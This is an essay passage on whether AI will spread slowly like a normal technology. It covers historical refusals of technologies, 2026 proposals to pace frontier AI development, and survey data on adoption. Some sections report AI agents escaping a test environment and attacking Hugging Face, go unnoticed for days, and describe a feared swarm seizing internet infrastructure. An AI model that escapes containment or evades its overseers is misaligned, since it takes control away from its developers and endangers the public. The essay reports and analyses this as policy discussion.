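In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi object to writers who treat AGI as a universal solvent for human institutions. On the view they reject, a sufficiently capable AI would make this history irrelevant, because software could do everything that a ministry or a company does and nobody would have to wait for the old organisation to change.

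Farrell and Shalizi describe markets, bureaucracies, democracy and large language models as social technologies, meaning systematic ways of reorganising relationships among people. A model connects its user with the many people who wrote the text it learned from, although the user seems to be dealing only with a machine. On this view, when a government office adopts a model, it adds new relationships to those already there, and the two affect each other in messy ways. Farrell and Shalizi think nobody can predict the results, but that researchers can study them as they happen.

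In an office that pays disability benefits, for example, much of the work is reading files and applying rules, which software may do well. But the office also has legal authority to grant or refuse a claim, a minister who answers for it, and a duty to hear appeals. Even if a model never made a mistake, legislators, judges and unions would still have to settle who is responsible for its decisions and whether a claimant can demand to see a person, and each group works on its own schedule.

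This is a better argument against institutions disappearing than against rapid change within them. An office can keep its name, powers and minister while AI replaces nearly all its staff. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about such a case, in which a leader replaces officials with AI that obeys every order. Farrell and Shalizi see AI as a further stage of a long industrial revolution, which they say brought enormous shocks.

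### From slow effects to slow decisions

Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about AI's effects, but it follows fairly directly that if those effects arrive over decades, so do most of the choices about them. Suppose AI becomes able to read medical scans better than radiologists in 2027, and hospitals take 25 years to make full use of it. The first hospitals to use it need a rule almost at once on who is liable for a missed tumour. A few years later, when medical schools can see how much work is left, they have to decide how many radiologists to train. The question of whether patients should have a right to a human reading may not become pressing until the 2040s, when human readings are rare.

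The later decisions would also be better informed. By 2032 a regulator could look at the results from the first fifty hospitals before another thousand bought the tool. If it turned out to be as poor as Epic's, the regulator could withdraw it from fifty hospitals instead of a whole country.

Social effects are also hard to foresee, which is another reason not to settle everything early. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a forecast of the years to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions eerily accurate but say its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. A parliament that had legislated in 2021 based on an accurate technical forecast might have spent its time on the wrong problems. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer what they call resilience, the ability to adapt quickly to effects nobody foresaw.

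But unforeseen effects can leave very little time to decide. Narayanan and Kapoor give the examples of AI companions and of chatbots whose flattery seems to feed some users' delusions, both of which surprised most observers. These products reached the public without going through a hospital or regulator. A doctor who uses AI has to consider malpractice liability, professional codes and the rules on medical devices, whereas a teenager with a phone only has to create an account. The slow-adoption argument is therefore much stronger for medicine or air traffic control than for consumer products.

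The argument also applies only to decisions that arise as AI spreads, not to those that arise as soon as someone has it. Some critics, including the AI Futures Project in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, also dispute the premise that advanced AI will spread slowly.

A government that wants faster growth may loosen the limits on how quickly AI is adopted, by weakening liability rules or letting AI systems approve loans and prescriptions unsupervised. Competition could also erode these limits. Newman raises the possibility that companies or countries with few scruples will adopt AI quickly and outcompete the careful ones, much as Uber disregarded taxi laws. A society that counts on decades to adapt may therefore have to decide quite early which limits to defend.

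### When the framework stops applying

Narayanan and Kapoor name recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI with ever less human help, as the main thing that could prove them wrong. In the 2025 guide they argued that it would not produce superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems' technical design. But in a footnote they acknowledged that they might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. They expected that if they were wrong, they would be wrong about their whole thesis, not just parts of it.

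By July 2026 this qualification had moved from a footnote into the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct and useful unless a discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work, so he would expect the effects on employment to take time even if AI research accelerated sharply. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate suggests that this discontinuity had not yet happened.

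The joint statement sets the limit at "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and that do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. The two sides agree that until then AI is broadly a normal technology. When AI takes over one task, people can move to another, and when it automates one part of research, another part becomes the bottleneck. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal at all if companies develop and deploy it within the next decade. People could no longer count on moving to new tasks, because AI would be better at switching too. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or no longer be useful.

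Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the present period will last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. In the joint statement, the three *AI 2027* authors who signed it gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

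Another reason Narayanan and Kapoor expect a long wait is that they don't think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory. They regard it as a joint property of a system and its environment, so building it would require feedback from the real world, which takes time. This makes its slow arrival partly a matter of definition. A model in a laboratory may be able to break into a bank's computers even if it lacks the experience of the world needed to count as strong AGI.

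The joint statement supports taking some measures before AI has spread. Both sides want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate systems during training, and governments to build the expertise to follow AI development. They agree that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also agree that a rapid increase in capabilities inside a company would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, if it happened in secret. A rule requiring the company to report such an increase has to be in force before the increase begins.

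## The case that societies can refuse, and how well refusal has held

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies partly on small refusals, such as a hospital's rule that a doctor must approve every prescription. On the refusal view, a company, a profession or a state can also refuse a whole class of systems, and as long as it does, it does not have to make the decisions those systems would have raised.

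### An alternative to winning the race

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace addressed people who fear that someone will build a machine that seizes control of the world. One response is to build a safer machine that takes control first. Grace thought people should obviously also consider trying to prevent such machines from being built, at least while nobody knew how dangerous they were.

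Much of the pressure to build AI quickly comes from the idea of a race, but racing makes sense only if the winner gets something worth having, as when two companies developing the same drug both want the patent. If the AI being built may well destroy the winner along with everyone else, coming first is hardly better than coming second, and both are worse than nobody building it. People who think their own AI would be safe will still want to race, so this argument persuades only those who already think the danger is large.

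Whether refusal works also depends on who bears the harm. One party can refuse alone when the harm falls on its own members, as when a school protects its pupils by keeping phones out of class, even if other schools allow them. But when the harm reaches outsiders, everyone who could cause it has to refuse. A company that declines to build a model that can design pathogens protects nobody if another company builds one.

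Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argued in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, including some that had looked inevitable. This challenges the common assumption that large-scale refusal cannot last. Maas listed about 160 candidate cases but noted that many still needed much more analysis. A case supports the refusal view only if somebody wanted the technology and could have had it but went without, and people also drop technologies that work badly or cost too much. Electric cars, for example, nearly vanished from the roads for most of the 20th century, probably more because of the poor batteries of the time than because of any decision to do without them.

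### Germs, embryos, reactors and airliners

In November 1969, after the United States had spent a quarter of a century developing biological weapons, President Nixon renounced them and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. His advisers doubted that the weapons were much use, since germs act slowly and drift with the wind, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that American research would show poorer states a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. The refusal was partly principled, but it also required the United States to give up very little. There is no good evidence that it has gone back on the decision in the 57 years since.

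The treaty that followed, the Biological Weapons Convention, held less well. In force since 1975, it forbids states to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. The United States kept to its own refusal despite the cheating, because that refusal had never depended on Soviet compliance.

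Human germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that the child will pass on to descendants. Gene-editing tools made this practical in the 2010s. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to try it in a pregnancy until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a court in Shenzhen sent him to prison for three years. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited the practice and none that expressly allowed it.

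No worldwide treaty forbids heritable genome editing, although the Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention forbids it in the roughly 30 European states that have ratified the convention. One known breach in more than a decade is a good record for a technique that many laboratories could attempt. But demand has also been weak, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have a clinic test several embryos and choose a healthy one, which is safer than editing. Nobody yet knows whether the prohibition would hold if editing became a cheap and safe way to give children a large advantage.

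Austria's rejection of nuclear power is a clearer case of refusing on principle. The country had finished building a reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, when it held a referendum in November 1978 on whether to switch it on, and 50.5% of voters said no. Parliament banned nuclear power a few weeks later and wrote the ban into the constitution in 1999. The refusal has lasted 48 years, and the plant has never run. Austrians had already paid for it, so poor economics can't explain why they left it idle. However, they have rivers and mountains that suit hydroelectric power, and they can import electricity, some of which comes from reactors across the border.

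The United States held no such vote. Utilities cancelled more than a hundred reactors, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, because construction costs had soared and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. These economic causes are hard to separate from public opposition, which led to stricter safety rules and longer licensing disputes, and both raised costs.

Supersonic airliners are a similar case. In March 1971 Congress stopped funding Boeing's version after a campaign about noise, pollution and public expense. Two years later American regulators banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which brought them prestige but lost money. It burned a great deal of fuel and, because of its sonic boom, was largely confined to ocean routes. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003.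 The American ban had stood for more than fifty years when, in June 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it.

In all four cases the people who refused had a tolerable substitute, such as nuclear deterrence, embryo testing, hydroelectric dams or ordinary jets. They also refused one application and kept the rest of the field, as Nixon did with microbiology and Congress did with aviation. The record is therefore more encouraging for someone who wants to keep AI out of a particular use than for someone who wants to stop companies from building more capable general models. Developers expect those models to be enormously profitable, and the obvious substitute for one is a rival's model.

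### The proposals of 2026

Some of those developers now say that they should go slower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had become better at helping to build its successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

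Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that worried people. He argued that an extra year or two with current models to study could greatly reduce the risk. He also said that society needs time for public deliberation, a concern close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry about crowded decisions.

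In November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend.

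The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted alone nearly worthless. He supposed that six more generations of models would take Anthropic to the point where it could no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, less than three months. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei recommends for everyone, add up to between 360 and 540 days, or about a year to a year and a half, which is roughly the time he had asked for in September. Both totals are generous, since they assume that all progress stops during each wait, when in practice researchers would carry on with the previous model.

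In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower figure means better prediction. Developers would commit not to pass a limit until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI, for instance by finding a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

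To set a common limit on training, companies would first have to agree on how to measure models against it. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do. Each piece is then easier to predict, so Anthropic would seem much closer to any limit measured per piece. Measuring per character would avoid this problem.

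A harder problem comes from how companies train models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal and published his company's figures, but he also described three drawbacks of using this measure as a limit, including that it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well, so a company could stay below the limit and still make its model more capable. If regulators capped computing power instead, they would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capabilities steady, because Kaplan reports that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities.

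While companies discussed limits, progress in pretraining sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, a company that pauses for six weeks gives up as much progress on this measure as it would once have given up in ten months, but safety researchers still get only six extra weeks to work.

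### Who is refusing

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry set its own pace. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that binds every company equally would keep the leader ahead. This gives outsiders a reason to want someone other than the leader to write the terms, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

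So far the US government has mostly let the companies set their own terms. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as an invitation for the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

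Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI want to go further than their employers in restraining AI development. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Madison Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. According to them, many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think researchers will solve the problem, and others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Staff can argue, leak or resign, but executives make the decisions, and several employees told Mills they feared the executives would put profit first.

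In November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Ali Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unfair business practices. Much of the groups' evidence is the companies' own warnings. For example, Anthropic had written in documents for investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

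Unlike a promise by a single company, a court order would bind all the defendants on the same day, so none would lose ground to the others. It would not bind developers in China, though, and by 13 November no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

Teachers can refuse on a much smaller scale without anyone's permission. Some have gone back to handwritten exams, and a teacher who collects phones at the door can be fairly sure that pupils wrote their own essays. Larger refusals in education have not lasted as well. New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023 and lifted the block that May. Pupils could still use it on their own phones, so the block could limit its use in class but not for homework. A teacher who wants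 homework to show what a pupil can do has to change the homework, whatever the school's policy on AI.

### Rivals who carry on

The usual objection to refusal is that somebody else will go ahead and benefit. Amodei himself raises this objection to a full stop. He calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. He also calls a six-week delay very substantial among American companies, which are seldom more than a few months apart, and a company with a three-month lead would give up half of it.

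Häggström replies that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He sides with those who want the companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness of the danger. If rivals carry on, one company's stopping delays the outcome by only a few weeks, so the case for stopping alone rests heavily on raising awareness. A leading company that closed its laboratory and said why might persuade a legislature to act, but it might also just lose its staff and customers to the next company. The historical cases don't settle this, because Britain and France lost money on the airliner that the United States had declined to build, whereas a rival that took over Anthropic's customers would probably make a great deal of money.

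Coordination removes much of this cost, but competing companies that agree to hold back a product may break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. That support is easier to arrange within one country than between two that distrust each other, and the Soviet anthrax programme shows the danger of agreements without inspections. Some facts about AI may be easier to check than a laboratory's stock of germs, because training a frontier model takes large data centres. It is much harder to see what researchers do with a finished model inside those data centres.

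A government can also try to slow the rival directly. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had postponed a new model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer. Since November 2026 the United States has also required licences for chips in data centres anywhere in the world that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. *The Business Times* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that another Chinese developer, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely loses access to this rented computing power.

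The DeepSeek case is evidence of a delay that has already happened, while Moonshot's figure is a forecast from a company that wants more chips and so has some reason to exaggerate. Chinese developers have still produced the best open-weight models in the world, so the controls have slowed them but have not stopped them from competing. If the controls hold Chinese companies back by several more months, American companies could wait that much longer without losing their lead over China. They would still have to agree among themselves to wait, because each one's nearest competitor is another American company.

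### Copies that anyone can run

Withholding a model keeps its abilities from the public only until an open-weight model matches them. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of about three months on its index of general capabilities. Suppose a company decides in April not to release a model that can find security flaws in hospital software. If an open-weight model with the same ability comes out in July, the company's refusal has kept that ability from the public for only three months. Hospitals can use that time to fix their software, perhaps with the company's help, as Anthropic has arranged for some defenders through Project Glasswing.

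Epoch AI's three-month gap may understate how long withholding a model delays an open-weight copy, for two reasons. First, Epoch AI compared models that the public could use. Companies often run a stronger model internally before they release it, so the gap between the first arrival of a capability and an open-weight copy is longer than three months. Second, developers of open models learn from closed ones, partly by training on their answers. They can't do that with a model they have no access to, so withholding it may itself delay the copy.

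But the time open-weight developers take to catch up also varies a good deal around the average, and hospitals need to know how long it will be for the ability that threatens them. An open-weight developer might match a closed model in programming within weeks but take a year to match it in biology. And a single developer who publishes a model with a dangerous ability permanently undoes everyone else's refusal. The Soviet weapons programme, by contrast, broke a treaty for years without supplying anthrax to anyone else. A refusal meant to keep a dangerous ability from the public has to include open-weight developers, most of whom are in a country where American law does not apply.

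### In use behind closed doors

A company that declines to release a model usually keeps using it. Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, according to Mills's sources. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. The models that attacked Hugging Face were also unreleased. In their complaint, the nonprofits describe hundreds of agents that escaped from OpenAI's supposedly protected environment, and allege that the company took days to notice.

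Refusing to release a model prevents some problems but not others. Strangers can't use it to write malware, and schools and employers have nothing new to adapt to, so decisions about those problems can wait. But the model may still escape, somebody may steal it, and the company may use it to build a stronger one, so society can't put off decisions about those risks. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A model that only its developer can use also gives that developer an advantage over everyone else, and MacAskill and Moorhouse count the concentration of power among their gravest challenges.

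Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to internal use, which makes it more relevant to this problem than a delayed release would be. Outsiders also need a way to tell whether a company is keeping to the wait. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Independent evaluators would check the figures.

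The nonprofit research group METR tried this kind of checking in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the removals leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Even insiders were unsure what much of the evidence meant.

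### A decision with an early deadline

Refusal is a decision too, and it is much easier to make before people depend on what is being refused. Austria kept its reactor shut with a single referendum because nobody had yet switched it on. Germany passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, when reactors supplied well over a quarter of its electricity. The government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision in 2011 after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. The last three closed in April 2023, 21 years after the first law. A country that wants to refuse AI judges or AI companions for children would similarly find it easier before courts dismiss their clerks and children grow attached to the companions.

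An early refusal also comes when people know least about what they are giving up. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Whether a delay is worth such losses depends on how long it lasts and what people learn from it. A government that waits to find out how useful and how harmful a technology is may lose the chance to refuse it easily. So even if societies can refuse, they still face early deadlines, including one for deciding whether to refuse.

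People then have to keep refusing, though the law can make this easier or harder. In the United States, a clause that Congress first added to an annual spending law in 2015 prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial of germline editing. The clause expires unless Congress renews it each year. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, and the full committee restored it. Austria's ban is in the constitution, so it continues until two-thirds of parliament votes to change it. A ban that must be renewed each year is easier to correct if it turns out to be a mistake, but also easier to lose by accident or through lobbying.

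One broad refusal could replace many separate decisions. If every developer refused to build systems that can do AI research without human help, governments could put off most of the decisions on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list, from the rights of digital minds to claims on asteroids. People who disagree on those questions might still agree to wait, and for different reasons: a trade unionist worried about jobs and a general worried about stolen models could support the same law.

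However, that single decision contains several others. Somebody has to choose the measure and the limit, appoint the inspectors, decide what to do about a developer who cheats, and say what would end the refusal. The proposals of 2026 have already run into most of these questions. Everyone who expects to gain from AI can also focus their lobbying on one law instead of dozens. A narrower refusal, such as not letting AI control nuclear weapons, meets far less resistance, and even *AI 2027* and its critics agree on that one. All four of the historical refusals were narrow. But a narrow refusal settles only one question, and a society that relied on them would need a long series, each made in time.

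A refusal can also crowd later decisions together if it ends abruptly. Suppose governments forbid a class of models for three years, while researchers keep improving the methods and companies keep building data centres. If the whole ban then ends on a single day, capabilities that would have arrived over three years could arrive within a few months, and societies would face the resulting decisions closer together than if there had been no ban. Governments could avoid this by settling some of the questions during the three years, or by lifting the ban in stages. Pachocki's successive limits would lift it in stages, with a new decision to make at each limit.

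## Is AI in fact spreading slowly?

How long societies have to adapt to AI, or to refuse it, depends partly on how fast people are taking it up. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports an early survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 39.4% of them used generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code. By comparison, the internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer 20% after three. But only 10.6% of workers used generative AI for work every day, and it assisted with an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

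People on both sides cite this survey. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, use the 39.4% as evidence that AI has spread faster than the computer or the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their original essay, pointed to the hours, which suggest that little work had changed. The two figures are compatible, because a free website that runs on a phone can reach many people before it affects much work. Bick and colleagues at first found that AI was spreading at work only about as fast as the personal computer had. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, which uses data from late 2024, finds that AI has spread faster than the personal computer at work too.

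### More users, about the same savings

The economists have since repeated the survey every quarter. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives results up to spring 2026:

| | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
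| Working hours in which AI assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours that AI saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The 4.1% for 2024 is above the top of the range in the original paper, so the two evidently don't measure hours in the same way. Comparing the old 0.5% with the new 6.3% would therefore suggest a boom that didn't happen. The new figures are also approximate, because respondents pick a range, such as one to four hours a day, and the economists take the midpoint of the lowest and highest totals that the answers allow, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*.

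Dividing the hours saved by the share of workers who used AI gives a rough estimate of how much time the average user saved. That was about 5.7% of working time in 2024 and 5.6% in 2026, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. Almost all the growth in total savings therefore came from more people using AI, even though the models improved greatly in between. The average may have stayed flat partly because newcomers use AI for less, which would hide gains among experienced users.

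Surveys with stricter questions find fewer users. In a study by Gallup and two nonprofit groups, 28% of American employees used AI at least weekly (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*). In late 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 21% of workers did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% a year earlier. Someone who asks a chatbot for a synonym has used AI that week, but may not count that as doing work with AI.

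In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026 for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which they used AI for. They call the result "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% used it in only one out of six. AI use did not pass 70% for any task. So even where AI clearly helps with a task, many people who do that task every day still do it without AI.

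Bick and colleagues think experience explains some of this. People who learn to use AI for one task tend to carry it over to other tasks, so use could deepen for years even if the models stopped improving. Employers also seem to matter. In the 2024 survey, 83% of workers whose employer encouraged AI used it, compared with 7% of those who reported no encouragement. That gap is very large, though some of it must come from employers encouraging AI where it is most useful.

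### A quarter of firms, or nine in ten

Estimates of how many firms use AI range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. The lowest comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, asking whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. In early October 2026, 24.6% said yes, up from 17.3% eleven months before, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. But most American businesses are tiny. Among those with at least 250 employees, the average over the latest six surveys was 40.7%, according to Willison's (2026) calculation in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*.

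A higher estimate comes from Ramp, which handles other companies' spending and can see which of them pay for AI. Its estimate misses free tools and counts subscriptions that nobody uses, and Ramp's customers may not be typical. Executives report even higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues), the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, over a third of whom worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several of these measures and warns against averaging them.

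| Source | Which firms | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, September–October 2026 | US businesses of every size | Any business function, past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | Ramp's US customers | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Firms in four countries | An executive reports that the firm actively uses AI | 69% |
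| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 | Organisations in 97 countries, many of them large | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

Changes in survey wording also make trends hard to follow. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% of businesses said yes. When it asked about any business function, the figure rose to about 18%. Since 19 October 2026, after an executive order, it has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", which may disrupt the series again. Comparisons between countries are no more reliable. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the United States is ahead of Europe in surveys of workers but behind in surveys of firms.

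Far fewer firms have reorganised their work around AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks, not to take any over. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 44% of respondents said their organisation was scaling AI up, compared with 38% a year earlier. But the share who attributed at least 5% of profits to AI and called its impact significant stayed at about 6%. Their organisations tended to have redesigned how work gets done. Most of the others have added AI without redesigning their work, much as mill owners swapped the steam engine for an electric motor and kept the shafts.

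### Output and jobs

If AI were already changing economies quickly, executives should be among the first to notice. But nine in ten of those Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported no effect on jobs or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Most used AI themselves, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. They predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but 37% attributed any profit to it, about the same as the year before.

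Effects on jobs have also been small, and in both directions. In the winter of 2025–26, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over six months. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 2.3% said AI had increased it, 2.0% said AI had decreased it and 95.7% said AI hadn't changed it. The answers two years earlier were almost the same. In Denmark, 41% of workers in the most exposed occupations had used ChatGPT at work by the end of 2023, but economists there found no measurable effect on earnings or hours.

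Executives have also overestimated how soon they would cut jobs. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. A year later, about half that share reported that it had. Even so, 39% now expect cuts in the coming year.

None of this is strong evidence that the effects will stay small. If workers turned all the time AI saves them, 2.2% of their hours, into extra output, American productivity would have risen by about 2.2% in the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, or 0.6% a year. Productivity normally grows by about 2% a year and often differs from that by a percentage point or more, so an effect this size is hard to see. Both sides should expect small effects at current levels of use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives a hint that deeper use might have larger effects. It found that firms that used AI in more functions and invested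 more in changing their operations were more likely to have cut jobs because of AI.

### Work that AI doesn't speed up

One reason hours saved don't turn into profits is that AI often speeds up only part of the work. Frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing, but most collaborate as much as before (Kemp 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). A manager who drafts a proposal in ten minutes may still have to wait days for a meeting to get it approved.

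This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that weren't causing the delay. However, work can pile up in front of the slow part even while the whole job gets faster. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten promising hypotheses a year and test eight, and with AI it thinks of twenty and tests twelve. Its backlog of untested hypotheses now grows by eight a year instead of two, even though it tests 50% more hypotheses.

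In other cases people have the tool but don't use it much. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports that, in a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, using it in at least half the weeks cut workers' time on email by over 3.5 hours a week. The average saving across everyone offered Copilot was only 1.3 hours, which suggests that many of them used it in fewer than half the weeks.

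Figures for firms that "use AI" may therefore include many where most employees don't use it. In May 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis surveyed businesses in its region about AI. Its *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* reports that 34% said a small share of their employees used AI regularly, and 25% said they were testing it. Heavy use can also be expensive. About 20% of respondents to Tinkoff and colleagues' survey said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

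### Programmers and doctors

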